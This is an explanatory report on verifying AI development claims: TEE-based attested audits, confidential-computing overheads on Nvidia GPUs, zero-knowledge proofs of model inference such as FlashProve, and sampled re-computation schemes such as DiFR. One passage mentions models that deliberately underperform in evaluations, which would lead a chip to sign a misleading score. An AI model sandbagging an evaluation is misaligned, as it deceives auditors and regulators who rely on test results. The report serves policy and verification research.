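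The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test program and a set of questions. A TEE then starts from a publicly available software image, creates a new key pair, and issues an attestation that ties the public key to that image. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model with the public key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions, and only the TEE can decrypt the uploads.

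The test runs in an inner compartment, where neither party's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces a single overall result. The chip signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement and the hashes go into a public log. The software image and the instructions for building it are also public, so outsiders can check what the TEE ran while the weights and the questions stay secret.

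When the developer offers the model to the public, it loads the weights into another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the one in the signed test result and stops if they differ. Each answer reaches the user with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the test result. A developer therefore can't pass the audit with one model and secretly serve another, and a user who receives a dangerous answer has evidence to show the regulator.

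Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a single small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that runs on ordinary processors without a GPU, and had to compress each weight to 4 bits to fit the model into memory. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and whether the model produces toxic text.

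The TEE produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for a GPU without one. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without a TEE and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper gives the TEE's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure actually compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. At the paper's prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from using a processor instead of a GPU, since the TEE itself only roughly doubles the cost.

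The compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, while an uncompressed copy on the GPU got 58.9%, though part of the difference comes from how much text each version could handle at once. The difference matters because a developer might submit a compressed model for testing and sell the full one. The protocol can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

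The result also depends on the quality of the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and if a model did that here, the chip would sign a misleading score. Because the test stays secret, outsiders have to take the auditor's and the regulator's word that it was rigorous. Customers in the regulator's own country may accept that, but a rival government probably would not.

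### What confidential computing costs now

Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version using GPUs with TEEs might bring the overhead down to about five times. The overhead measured on newer hardware is far lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off and changed nothing else.

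| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference, one GPU, updated software | under 1% |
| Inference, four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference, eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Inference, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The inference figures are losses of speed under favourable conditions. With eight GPUs and very short answers, the loss reached 14%.

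Confidential mode is slower because it encrypts the data passing between the chips. The calculations take no longer than usual. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a task. vLLM, a widely used inference program, sends about 185 small tasks for each step of an answer, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. Software that bundles the tasks together and copies results in the background removes nearly all of this delay, which explains the gap between the first and fourth rows of the table.

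Training is different because the GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data with each other, and they encrypt all of it. Better software can't remove the resulting slowdown. Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 41 billion and 43 billion weights, and training time rose by 24% in one run that used less precise arithmetic.

Other measurements vary. Nvidia tested its newer B300 and reported a loss of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model on an older H200 and lost 35% to 63%. Their losses shrank as they served more requests at once, as one would expect if fixed delays were the cause, so their software may account for much of the difference.

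Performance overhead is therefore no longer a good reason for developers to reject attestation for inference on current hardware, but it is harder to dismiss for training. At 10–13% overhead, the six-week run on 20,000 chips in the earlier example would take another four or five days. That delay matters in a close race but could be tolerable if rivals faced the same one. However, this estimate extrapolates from a measurement on one server to a run on 2,500.

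### From eight chips to twenty thousand

Published accounts differ on whether confidential computing works on more than one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not, and Ansari repeated this in April 2026, relying on earlier work. Two Nvidia documents from August 2025 also seem to contradict each other. In one, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe up to eight Blackwell GPUs sharing one confidential virtual machine, but the other, a set of release notes, allows only one GPU.

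The white paper probably described what the hardware could do, while the release notes described the software Nvidia was shipping that month, since the notes call the restriction temporary. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use, and Asad and Grunseid ran eight together. The position for each generation is as follows.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Data passing between the GPUs |
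|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 GPU, or 8 in a special mode | Unencrypted in the 8-GPU mode |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia | Encrypted |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Nvidia left out encryption between the GPUs to make them faster. A customer who trusts the building's security may accept this, but it is a serious gap if the building's owner is the party under suspicion.

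Nvidia announced the 72-GPU rack of its newest generation, Vera Rubin, in January 2026, with sales through partners to begin in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack has entered production. Attestation at this scale is new even to Nvidia. The summary of an Nvidia talk in the programme of a June industry conference, CC Summit (2026), lists attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system among the challenges.

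A frontier training run uses many more chips than any of these groups contains. The 20,000 chips in the example would make 2,500 groups of eight, or about 278 of the new racks. Nvidia is working on a site in Japan that will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, or about 382 racks.

The groups also have to exchange data throughout the run. GPUs in different servers normally send data directly to network cards, but confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell blocks this, so the data has to take a slower, encrypted route through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this delay, so the overhead of confidential training across many servers could be well above 10–13%. They expect a new industry standard to allow direct transfers again once both GPUs and network cards support it.

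Even with a fast connection, the verifier would have to combine thousands of separate reports. Valid reports would show that each group had started approved software, but without further evidence they would not show that the groups were all working on the declared run, or how long they spent on it.

Developers could already use attestation for smaller jobs. Asad and Grunseid served a model with 397 billion weights from a single server of eight B200 GPUs, so a developer could run an attested safety test on a large model or attest to which model is answering its customers.

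### Trusting the maker, its government and the owner

Attestation lets the verifier trust the chip maker instead of the prover's word. Nvidia puts the attestation secret into each GPU, signs the firmware, says which certificates are still valid and publishes the measurements that count as correct. If Nvidia approved firmware that misreports, or someone stole its signing keys, a false report could pass every check.

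Outsiders cannot easily check whether that trust is justified. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to piece together how the system works from patents, the public parts of Nvidia's software and the messages passing between components, and a treaty inspector would have at least as much trouble. Nvidia's patents and presentations are inconsistent about which part of the chip carries out attestation. The researchers found that the system protected most bulk data but left some information about its activity exposed, and in places might allow partial interference with its operation. They reported these findings to Nvidia. They also found 1,042 places where the chip still responded to outside requests in confidential mode, with no public explanation of what most of them were for.

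Verifiers may also distrust the chipmaker's government. A Chinese verifier would have to consider whether Washington could order Nvidia to approve altered firmware for an American developer. Even if the verifier didn't believe this had happened, being unable to tell would be reason enough for doubt. If the developer were Chinese and used Nvidia chips, American inspectors would have little reason to doubt the signatures, but Beijing might fear that the chips were leaking secrets. With Chinese-made chips, these suspicions would be reversed.

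The objection has less force between American companies, since most of them already trust Nvidia with their most valuable work. Google is an exception because it designs its own AI chips, and a report about Google's workload signed with Google's key would be little stronger than a pledge. The Cambridge experiment had a similar weakness because Amazon both supplied the TEE and ran the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers so that each party can choose whose attestation to believe, although a break in any one of the TEEs could then leak the weights.

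Confidential computing was developed for customers who worry about hackers and prying cloud staff. A cloud company that broke into its customers' work would risk its business, but the prover in an AI agreement owns the machine and may itself want to cheat. It controls the building and can keep a chip for years, and if it is a state, it also has laboratories.

Researchers have broken attestation on commercial chips they had physical access to. The vendors maintain that they never promised to prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's design covers "basic physical attacks", such as attempts to read data passing along a server's connections, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues describe the same exclusion for the Intel and AMD processors that Nvidia's system depends on. They add that opening up a modern GPU is difficult and likely to destroy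 it. This offers some protection against a company with a few engineers, but less against a government that can afford to destroy many GPUs in the attempt.

Ansari therefore gives TEEs two ratings. Attestation for ordinary regulation could build on existing products in the near term, but a version fit for treaties "requires R&D", because commercial security still falls well short of resisting a state that physically holds the chips. Part of his case relies on the outdated claim that TEEs support only single GPUs, but his point about physical access does not.

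He argues that it would be enough for a treaty if tampering with a chip left marks that an inspector could find, so states should not wait for chips that none of them can open. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to their seals and cameras. This goal is more realistic, and it would deter a prover that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Someone would still have to examine the hardware in the data centre, so attestation could make inspections less frequent but not unnecessary.

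## Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check the result of a computation without trusting the chip that ran it. The prover supplies a file with the result, and anyone can run a program that tests whether the file supports the claim. A Chinese inspector and an American one can each check the mathematics of the proof for themselves, whereas every attestation report depends on a manufacturer's key. However, making the proof takes far more computing than getting the result did.

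### What a proof guarantees

A well-known puzzle shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Anna is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. Ben says that one is red and the other green, and wants to convince her without revealing which is which. Anna puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ben then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Anna is almost certain that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

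*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026), a paper on auditing language models, defines three properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true claim, as Ben always can if the balls differ. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the secret data except that the claim is true.

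Proofs of AI computation need a fourth property, succinctness, which means that checking the proof is much quicker than repeating the computation. Otherwise the verifier would need a data centre of its own. Proof systems that have all four properties, and in which the prover sends a single file instead of answering questions, are called zk-SNARKs.

### How to prove where an answer came from

Suppose a developer wants to show that a particular model gave a particular answer. The published systems use different mathematics, but they generally work like this:

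1. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes all of them. This works like a hash commitment, except that the developer can later prove facts about the weights without ever revealing them.
2. The developer and the verifier agree on the equations that the model consists of.
3. The developer runs the model on the prompt using whole numbers and records the intermediate results.
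4. It computes a proof that the recorded numbers satisfy every equation and that the weights match the fingerprint.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer.

The developer converts the model's numbers to whole numbers by scaling them. For example, a small unit of a model with weights 0.5 and −0.25 and inputs 1.2 and 0.8 computes 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the developer multiplies every weight and input by 100, the equation becomes 50 × 120 − 25 × 80 = 4,000, and dividing the result by 10,000 gives 0.4.

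Most of a model's work consists of sums like this one, but some functions have no simple equation, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) handles these functions with a public table of 65,536 inputs and their outputs, and the prover shows that each pair of numbers it used appears in the table. To prove that 12 ÷ 4 is 3, the prover shows that 3 × 4 is 12. In Wang's tests on small models, the tables did almost no harm, changing perplexity by less than 0.0001.

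The proof can be short because of a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 5. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can have the same value at no more than d points. The prover encodes its long record of numbers as a polynomial. Changing even one number produces a different polynomial, and a test at a single random point will almost certainly expose the difference. If the highest power is one million and there are 10³⁸ points to choose from, the chance of missing the difference is at most 1 in 10³².

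A procedure called sumcheck applies this to sums. In about 30 short exchanges, it reduces a claim about a billion terms to a claim about one random point. FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in November 2026, runs roughly 2,000 sumchecks for each proof, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. The prover derives the random points from a hash of everything it has produced so far. It can't predict the hash, so the verifier doesn't have to be present to choose the points, and the exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later.

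Wang's NanoZK proves each layer of a model separately, so several machines can work on the proof at once. Each layer's proof includes a fingerprint of the layer's input and another of its output, which the verifier uses to check that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Wang calculates that a false proof for a 32-layer model would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

### Rounding and the public architecture

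AI chips normally calculate with floating-point numbers rather than whole numbers. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. If a chip kept three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different machines.

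Writing all this rounding into the equations would make the proof much larger, so Liang and colleagues, like the makers of most such systems, prove statements about a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. The copy usually gives the same output as the original. But when two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later word may change too.

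A developer that served the floating-point model could therefore give an honest answer and be unable to prove it. Completeness protects developers only if they serve exactly the model that the equations describe. Otherwise the verifier again has to tell a malfunction from cheating, even though the proof system itself almost never produces a wrong result.

Another difficulty is that the verifier has to know the equations, which reveal the model's architecture, including the number of layers, their size and how they connect. FlashProve hides the weights and the intermediate results but not the architecture, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of its technical report. Revealing the architecture does Meta no harm, since Meta publishes the models that researchers use in these tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their architecture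 secret, and rivals who learned it would gain some of their research without doing it themselves.

Prompts can be sensitive too. An inspector who checks a company's traffic would see other people's prompts, whereas a customer who checks an answer already knows the prompt. NanoZK can hide the prompt from an inspector, but not from the company that runs the model.

### What the published speeds measure

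For years, these proofs took too much computation to feature in serious proposals. Proof systems typically take at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, because they add computationally intensive cryptographic operations to every elementary step, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The published speeds are hard to compare because some are for a single token and others are for one pass, in which the model processes a whole stretch of text at once.

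| System | What the developers timed | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One pass of a model the size of GPT-2 | Processor, 32 threads | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds |
| NanoZK | One block of a very small model | One processor | 94 seconds |
| VerInf | One pass over 1,000 tokens, 400 billion weights | DGX Spark, a desktop machine | 14.3 hours |
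| FlashProve | One pass over 1,024 tokens, same model as VerInf | One H100 GPU | 58 seconds |
| FlashProve | 24 such passes in one batch | One H100 GPU | 223 seconds |

ZKML and zkLLM, both from 2024, are the important early papers. ZKML needed an hour to prove a pass of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, which was already tiny by 2024 standards. zkLLM moved the work to a GPU and proved a pass of a model about 100 times larger in 803 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds per token.

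Wang's 94 seconds are for a single block, the repeating unit of a language model, and that block is a sixth as wide as one of GPT-2's. Wang's times for the whole of GPT-2, about 14 minutes on one GPU or two minutes on twelve, are projections that assume a speed-up other software has achieved on larger problems.

A figure for one token can be even more misleading. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on one CPU core, but the preprint doesn't describe its experimental setup. The gap between that figure and zkLLM's 0.4 seconds mostly reflects the difference between a CPU core and a GPU.

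### FlashProve

Anthropic's security researchers built FlashProve with cryptographers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that makes proof systems for blockchains. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. According to the post, such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

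The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Each of its mixture layers contains 128 groups of weights, called experts, and routes each token to one of them and to an expert that all tokens share. Only about 17 billion weights are active for any token. FlashProve does the computationally heavy part of the proof only for the active weights, and it proves that the model used the right experts without revealing which they were. In a public version compressed to 4 bits each, the weights take up 232 GB and don't fit on one GPU, so the software loads them a section at a time.

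Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes for each model and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. The verifier downloads about 6.5 MB once, plus a proof of about 19 MB for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, so a verifier with many proofs would do best to check a separate proof on each thread.

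Proving 24 requests in a batch raises the speed from about 17 tokens a second to 110. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, but Anthropic says in its performance guide that this size is unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

These speeds count every token in the 1,024-token window, most of which the model only reads. In the main test, each proof checked one output token, showing that the committed model gave its highest score to the token that came after the prompt. The researchers also checked every token of the replies, and 孙 reports that this made no measurable difference to the proving time. The speed was about 39 tokens a second when counting only the reply tokens.

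FlashProve's most serious practical limit is its context window, which holds about 750 English words, including both the prompt and the reply. An AI agent working on a research problem can read and write many times that in a few minutes, and people who want to slow automated research worry about this sort of inference. The start-up Attestable says its system handles 16,000 tokens, though noze notes that Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results.

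FlashProve also makes its proofs after the model has answered, so users don't have to wait. If someone has tampered with an answer, the user may act on it before the proof fails. The delay matters less to a verifier who is checking whether a rival kept a promise last month.

### What 70 to 95 times means

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. This range comes from tests of one model, Maverick, on eight H100s. The researchers ran it with vLLM, the inference program used in the confidential-computing tests, and compared GPU time per request. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time in the batch of 24 and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load they tried. Busy GPUs waste less time, so the higher figure is probably closer to the overhead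 of a commercial service.

According to 孙, however, the comparison for the batch of 24 counted only prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. Prefill takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, because the GPU processes all the prompt tokens together, while each reply token depends on the one before. For a long reply, running the model normally would take more GPU time and the proof would take about the same, so the ratio should be lower than 72. The arithmetic also differed, as vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick and FlashProve proved a whole-number version of the 4-bit one. The figure of 70 to 95 is a fair summary of this test but not a fixed ratio for every answer and model.

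The claimed speedup over earlier systems needs more caution. 杨 reports that FlashProve is 5,500 times faster than its predecessor, which is consistent with a comparison to VerInf's 14.3 hours. But VerInf ran on a desktop machine and proved one request at a time. Without batching, FlashProve is about 900 times faster, and part of that comes from the H100. zkLLM may be a better comparison, because the 13-billion-weight model it proved requires about as much work per token as Maverick, which has 17 billion active weights. By that comparison, proving became about 40 times faster between 2024 and 2026, partly because of a newer GPU and batching.

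A developer could prove only a small fraction of its responses. If proving a response took 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating it, proving 1% of responses would increase the developer's total computing by 70% to 95%. To keep the increase below 5%, it could prove only about one response in 1,400 to 1,900. Confidential mode on current Nvidia GPUs slows inference by a few per cent and covers every response, so a verifier who trusts Nvidia has little reason to ask for proofs.

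A small sample can still deter large-scale cheating if the verifier picks the responses at random after the developer has sent them. If the verifier demands proof of one response in 1,900, a developer that secretly used a different model for 10,000 responses would have a 99.5% chance of being caught. For 100 responses, the chance would be 5%. Proofs at today's prices therefore suit promises about what a developer does routinely, such as serving customers only with an approved model.

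These proofs also suit small amounts of important work. Anthropic suggests, for example, using them to prove that a model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce proofs for a million tokens in about two and a half hours. A company could give a regulator such evidence for a safety test today, if the test fitted into short windows.

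### Checking the proof system itself

A verifier who doesn't have to trust a chip maker still has to trust the design of the proof system and the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve addresses this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It uses Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also includes a slow verifier program written in Lean, with a proof that the program accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster verifier, written in the ordinary language C++, gave the same verdict on every test proof.

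Pogorelec reports two gaps that Anthropic acknowledges. The protocol exists as a paper, Lean definitions and running code, but the team doesn't guarantee that all three match, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and code by hand. The software that makes the proofs also hasn't been formally verified. A bug there couldn't get a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could make an honest developer's proofs fail or leak information about its weights, so this gap should concern the developer more than the verifier.

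Reading the Lean statements is a large job. 杨 reports that Lean code makes up about 95% of the repository, nearly 400 MB, and that Claude did much of the work on the project, including writing and reviewing code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises that Lean code written by AI is an important signal but needs some tests before anyone relies on it. Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to make sure that the definitions describe the system in use. A Chinese verifier would want its own experts to do that for a system that an American AI company designed and its AI model largely wrote. Those experts could do so because the code is public, whereas nobody outside Nvidia can check the inside of a GPU in the same way.

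All these proofs also depend on cryptography remaining secure. FlashProve relies on a hash function, BLAKE2, and should withstand quantum computers. NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had used AI to find cryptographic weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

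### Proofs that take milliseconds

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues described a method that gives up some certainty for speed, taking milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes. It relies on the observation that two models with substantially different outputs must also differ in their internal calculations.

The prover runs the model and commits to all its activations, the numbers that its units compute. The verifier picks a random output unit and asks for its activation and those of all the units that feed into it. It checks that these numbers and the committed weights satisfy the equation for that unit. Then it picks one of the feeding units at random, checks it in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the input. If every check succeeds, the verifier accepts the answer.

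The researchers first considered checking isolated units, but in their experiments the differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers, so a check on an early layer would often have missed them. A complete path always runs through the late layers and ends at the real prompt, which the prover can't alter. They tested the method on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. It always distinguished models that behaved very differently, and it caught several more deliberate attempts at forgery.

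A full proof shows that every step of the calculation was correct. This method provides only what the paper calls "other-model soundness", meaning that the verifier can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the declared one, but not necessarily one that behaves almost the same. Experiments suggest that it resists other kinds of cheating, but there is no mathematical guarantee. The researchers recommend the method where the verifier can check many answers and the prover is a covert adversary, meaning one with something to lose if caught.

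The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees some of the model's weights and activations. This wouldn't matter for an open model, but each check of a secret model would reveal a little more of it to a rival. The paper discusses ways to hide this information, and according to it, the resulting method should still be much faster than a full proof.

Anchuri and colleagues propose another protocol for cases where two servers run the same model and at least one of them is honest. If the servers disagree about an answer, the verifier narrows the disagreement down to a single step that it can check itself. Doubling the size of the model adds only a few rounds to this search. Both servers need the weights, though, so rivals could use the protocol only for models they were willing to share.

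### Proofs of training

Most limits on AI would cover training, which is much harder to prove than inference. A complete proof would have to cover every training step, including the forward pass (the model's predictions), the backward pass (the calculation of each weight's share of the error) and the optimizer's adjustment of the weights. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

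Their own system, zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, avoids the problem by proving the finished model's score on a test. The auditor first chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before seeing the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Once the auditor reveals the texts, the developer runs the model on them and proves the score without revealing the weights.

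Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These figures are for texts of 512 tokens and cover only the main operations, which the researchers timed separately, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

The proof covers only forward passes through an existing model, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training. It leaves out the backward pass, the optimizer and the training data. A verifier would not learn how long training took or how many chips it used, and so could not tell from the proof whether a developer had obeyed a limit on computing.

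The method is better suited to limits on what a model can do. Its standard score converts directly into perplexity, the measure used in the limit that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed. A developer could prove that a committed model's perplexity was not below the agreed limit, but it might have a better model that it had never committed to.

Proofs about training are still at the research stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that want to prove how much computing a training run used. Anchuri and colleagues point out that a developer can tolerate a slower proof for training than for inference, because it trains a model far less often than the model answers a question. But even doubling the computing needed for a frontier training run would be too much for most developers.

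### What else the chips were doing

A proof of inference shows that a declared answer came from a committed model. Anthropic suggests that a regulator could demand such proofs to support a rule that certain chips may only answer requests and not train stronger models. But the proofs can't show that the prover ran nothing else, so, as 孙 points out, they couldn't rule out training at the same time.

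Proofs of a company's answers could rule out training only if those answers accounted for nearly all the work its chips could do. At FlashProve's measured overhead, a company with 1,000 GPUs answering requests would need another 70,000 to 95,000 to prove every answer. It could prove a sample instead, but it would then need some other way to show that the answers in its records used nearly all of the chips' capacity.

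A proof also does not identify the chips that did the work. FlashProve's proofs depend only on the weights, the prompt and the answer, and a company can make them later on separate machines. A valid proof would look the same whether the answer came from a declared data centre or a secret one. Baker and colleagues list four claims that a verifier must establish. Proofs of inference can therefore support the claim that declared work is as reported and, where a rule concerns which model a company may serve, the claim that it complies. They provide almost no evidence about undeclared work on known chips, and none about hidden data centres.

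## Re-running a sample of the declared work

The plainest way to check a reported computation is to do it again. Repeating everything would take a second data centre, so the published schemes repeat only a small random sample. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sketches how two rival states might do this:

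1. The prover keeps a full record of its work, which devices on the data centre's cables capture, and the verifier receives a hash commitment for each entry.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the entries at random.
3. The prover loads those entries, with the prompts, outputs and weights, into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
4. These computers check the entries against the hashes and run the jobs again.
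5. Both sides see the verdict, which normally reveals only whether the entries passed.

The prover has to commit to every entry before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If it can't produce an entry that matches its hash, it fails the check outright. If the hash matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides again have to tell cheating from a malfunction.

Re-computation requires a machine that both sides trust, other than the prover's own, to load the weights and the customers' prompts, whereas a zero-knowledge proof keeps the secret data on the prover's machines. But re-computation takes far less GPU time. FlashProve's proofs took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, while a re-run takes about as much as the original job, and often less, because the GPU can process a finished reply as quickly as a prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025),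 in *DiFR*, put that gain at three to five times.

### How many entries to check

If a share f of the entries is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f of the entries is false, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on an honest entry, and the cheating goes undetected only if all n checks land on honest entries. With 1% of entries false and 300 checks, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. The size of the record hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million entries as for a hundred thousand.

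| Entries checked | Detection if 1% are false | Detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A sample of 300 entries will usually miss rare violations. If one entry in a million is false, the sample has only a 0.03% chance of including a false one.

Re-running a sample can take very little computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a verifier that re-runs 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active weights. If the prover misreported 0.1% of its requests, the verifier would have a 96% chance of noticing. The re-runs would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind the daily traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The requests are drawn in 50 batches of 64, but the 96% figure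 is calculated as if each request were an independent check, so it is too high if false entries are bunched together.

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict or influence which entries the verifier checks. It also assumes that the record is complete, because the verifier cannot sample work that the prover left out, and that a check always detects a false entry. If checks detected only half of the false entries, 300 checks would have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a prover who falsified 1% of the entries.

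The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of entries checked. If one honest entry in a thousand fails to match when re-run, a verifier who checks 300 entries from an honest prover has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The scheme therefore needs honest re-runs to match almost every time, which is difficult with AI models.

### Why the same model gives different outputs

As with zero-knowledge proofs, rounding causes the problem, because it makes a result depend on the order of the additions. That order depends on conditions that users never see. An inference server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects which of several small programs, called kernels, the GPU uses for its multiplications. Each kernel may add the numbers in a different order. A different type of GPU or software version can also change the order.

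These effects can change the text of a model's replies. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness, yet it produced 80 different replies.

The underlying differences are tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports measurements on models that turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. Changing the batch size moved those numbers by about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, so a prover could record what caused the variation. A verifier can either allow for the variation or try to reproduce the conditions exactly.

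### Testing outputs within a tolerance

DiFR, published in November 2025, allows for the variation. A model scores every possible next token, then the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the prover discloses the seed, the verifier can feed the prompt and the reply into its own copy of the model, add the same random numbers and see which tokens that copy would have picked.

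In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, DiFR measures how far the reported token's total fell below that of the verifier's token. Suppose the prover reported "home" and the verifier's copy produces "house". If the total is 7.30 for "home" and 7.31 for "house", rounding is a likely explanation, but not if the total for "home" is only 4.10. DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various machines.

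Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, deliberately making changes to see whether the test would detect them. When they replaced a model with a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, as few as 300 tokens were enough to tell the copy from the original with an accuracy score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

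The largest model's results varied more from one honest machine to another. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different GPUs, the standard test could not reliably detect a 10% increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The test could reliably detect this increase when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover.

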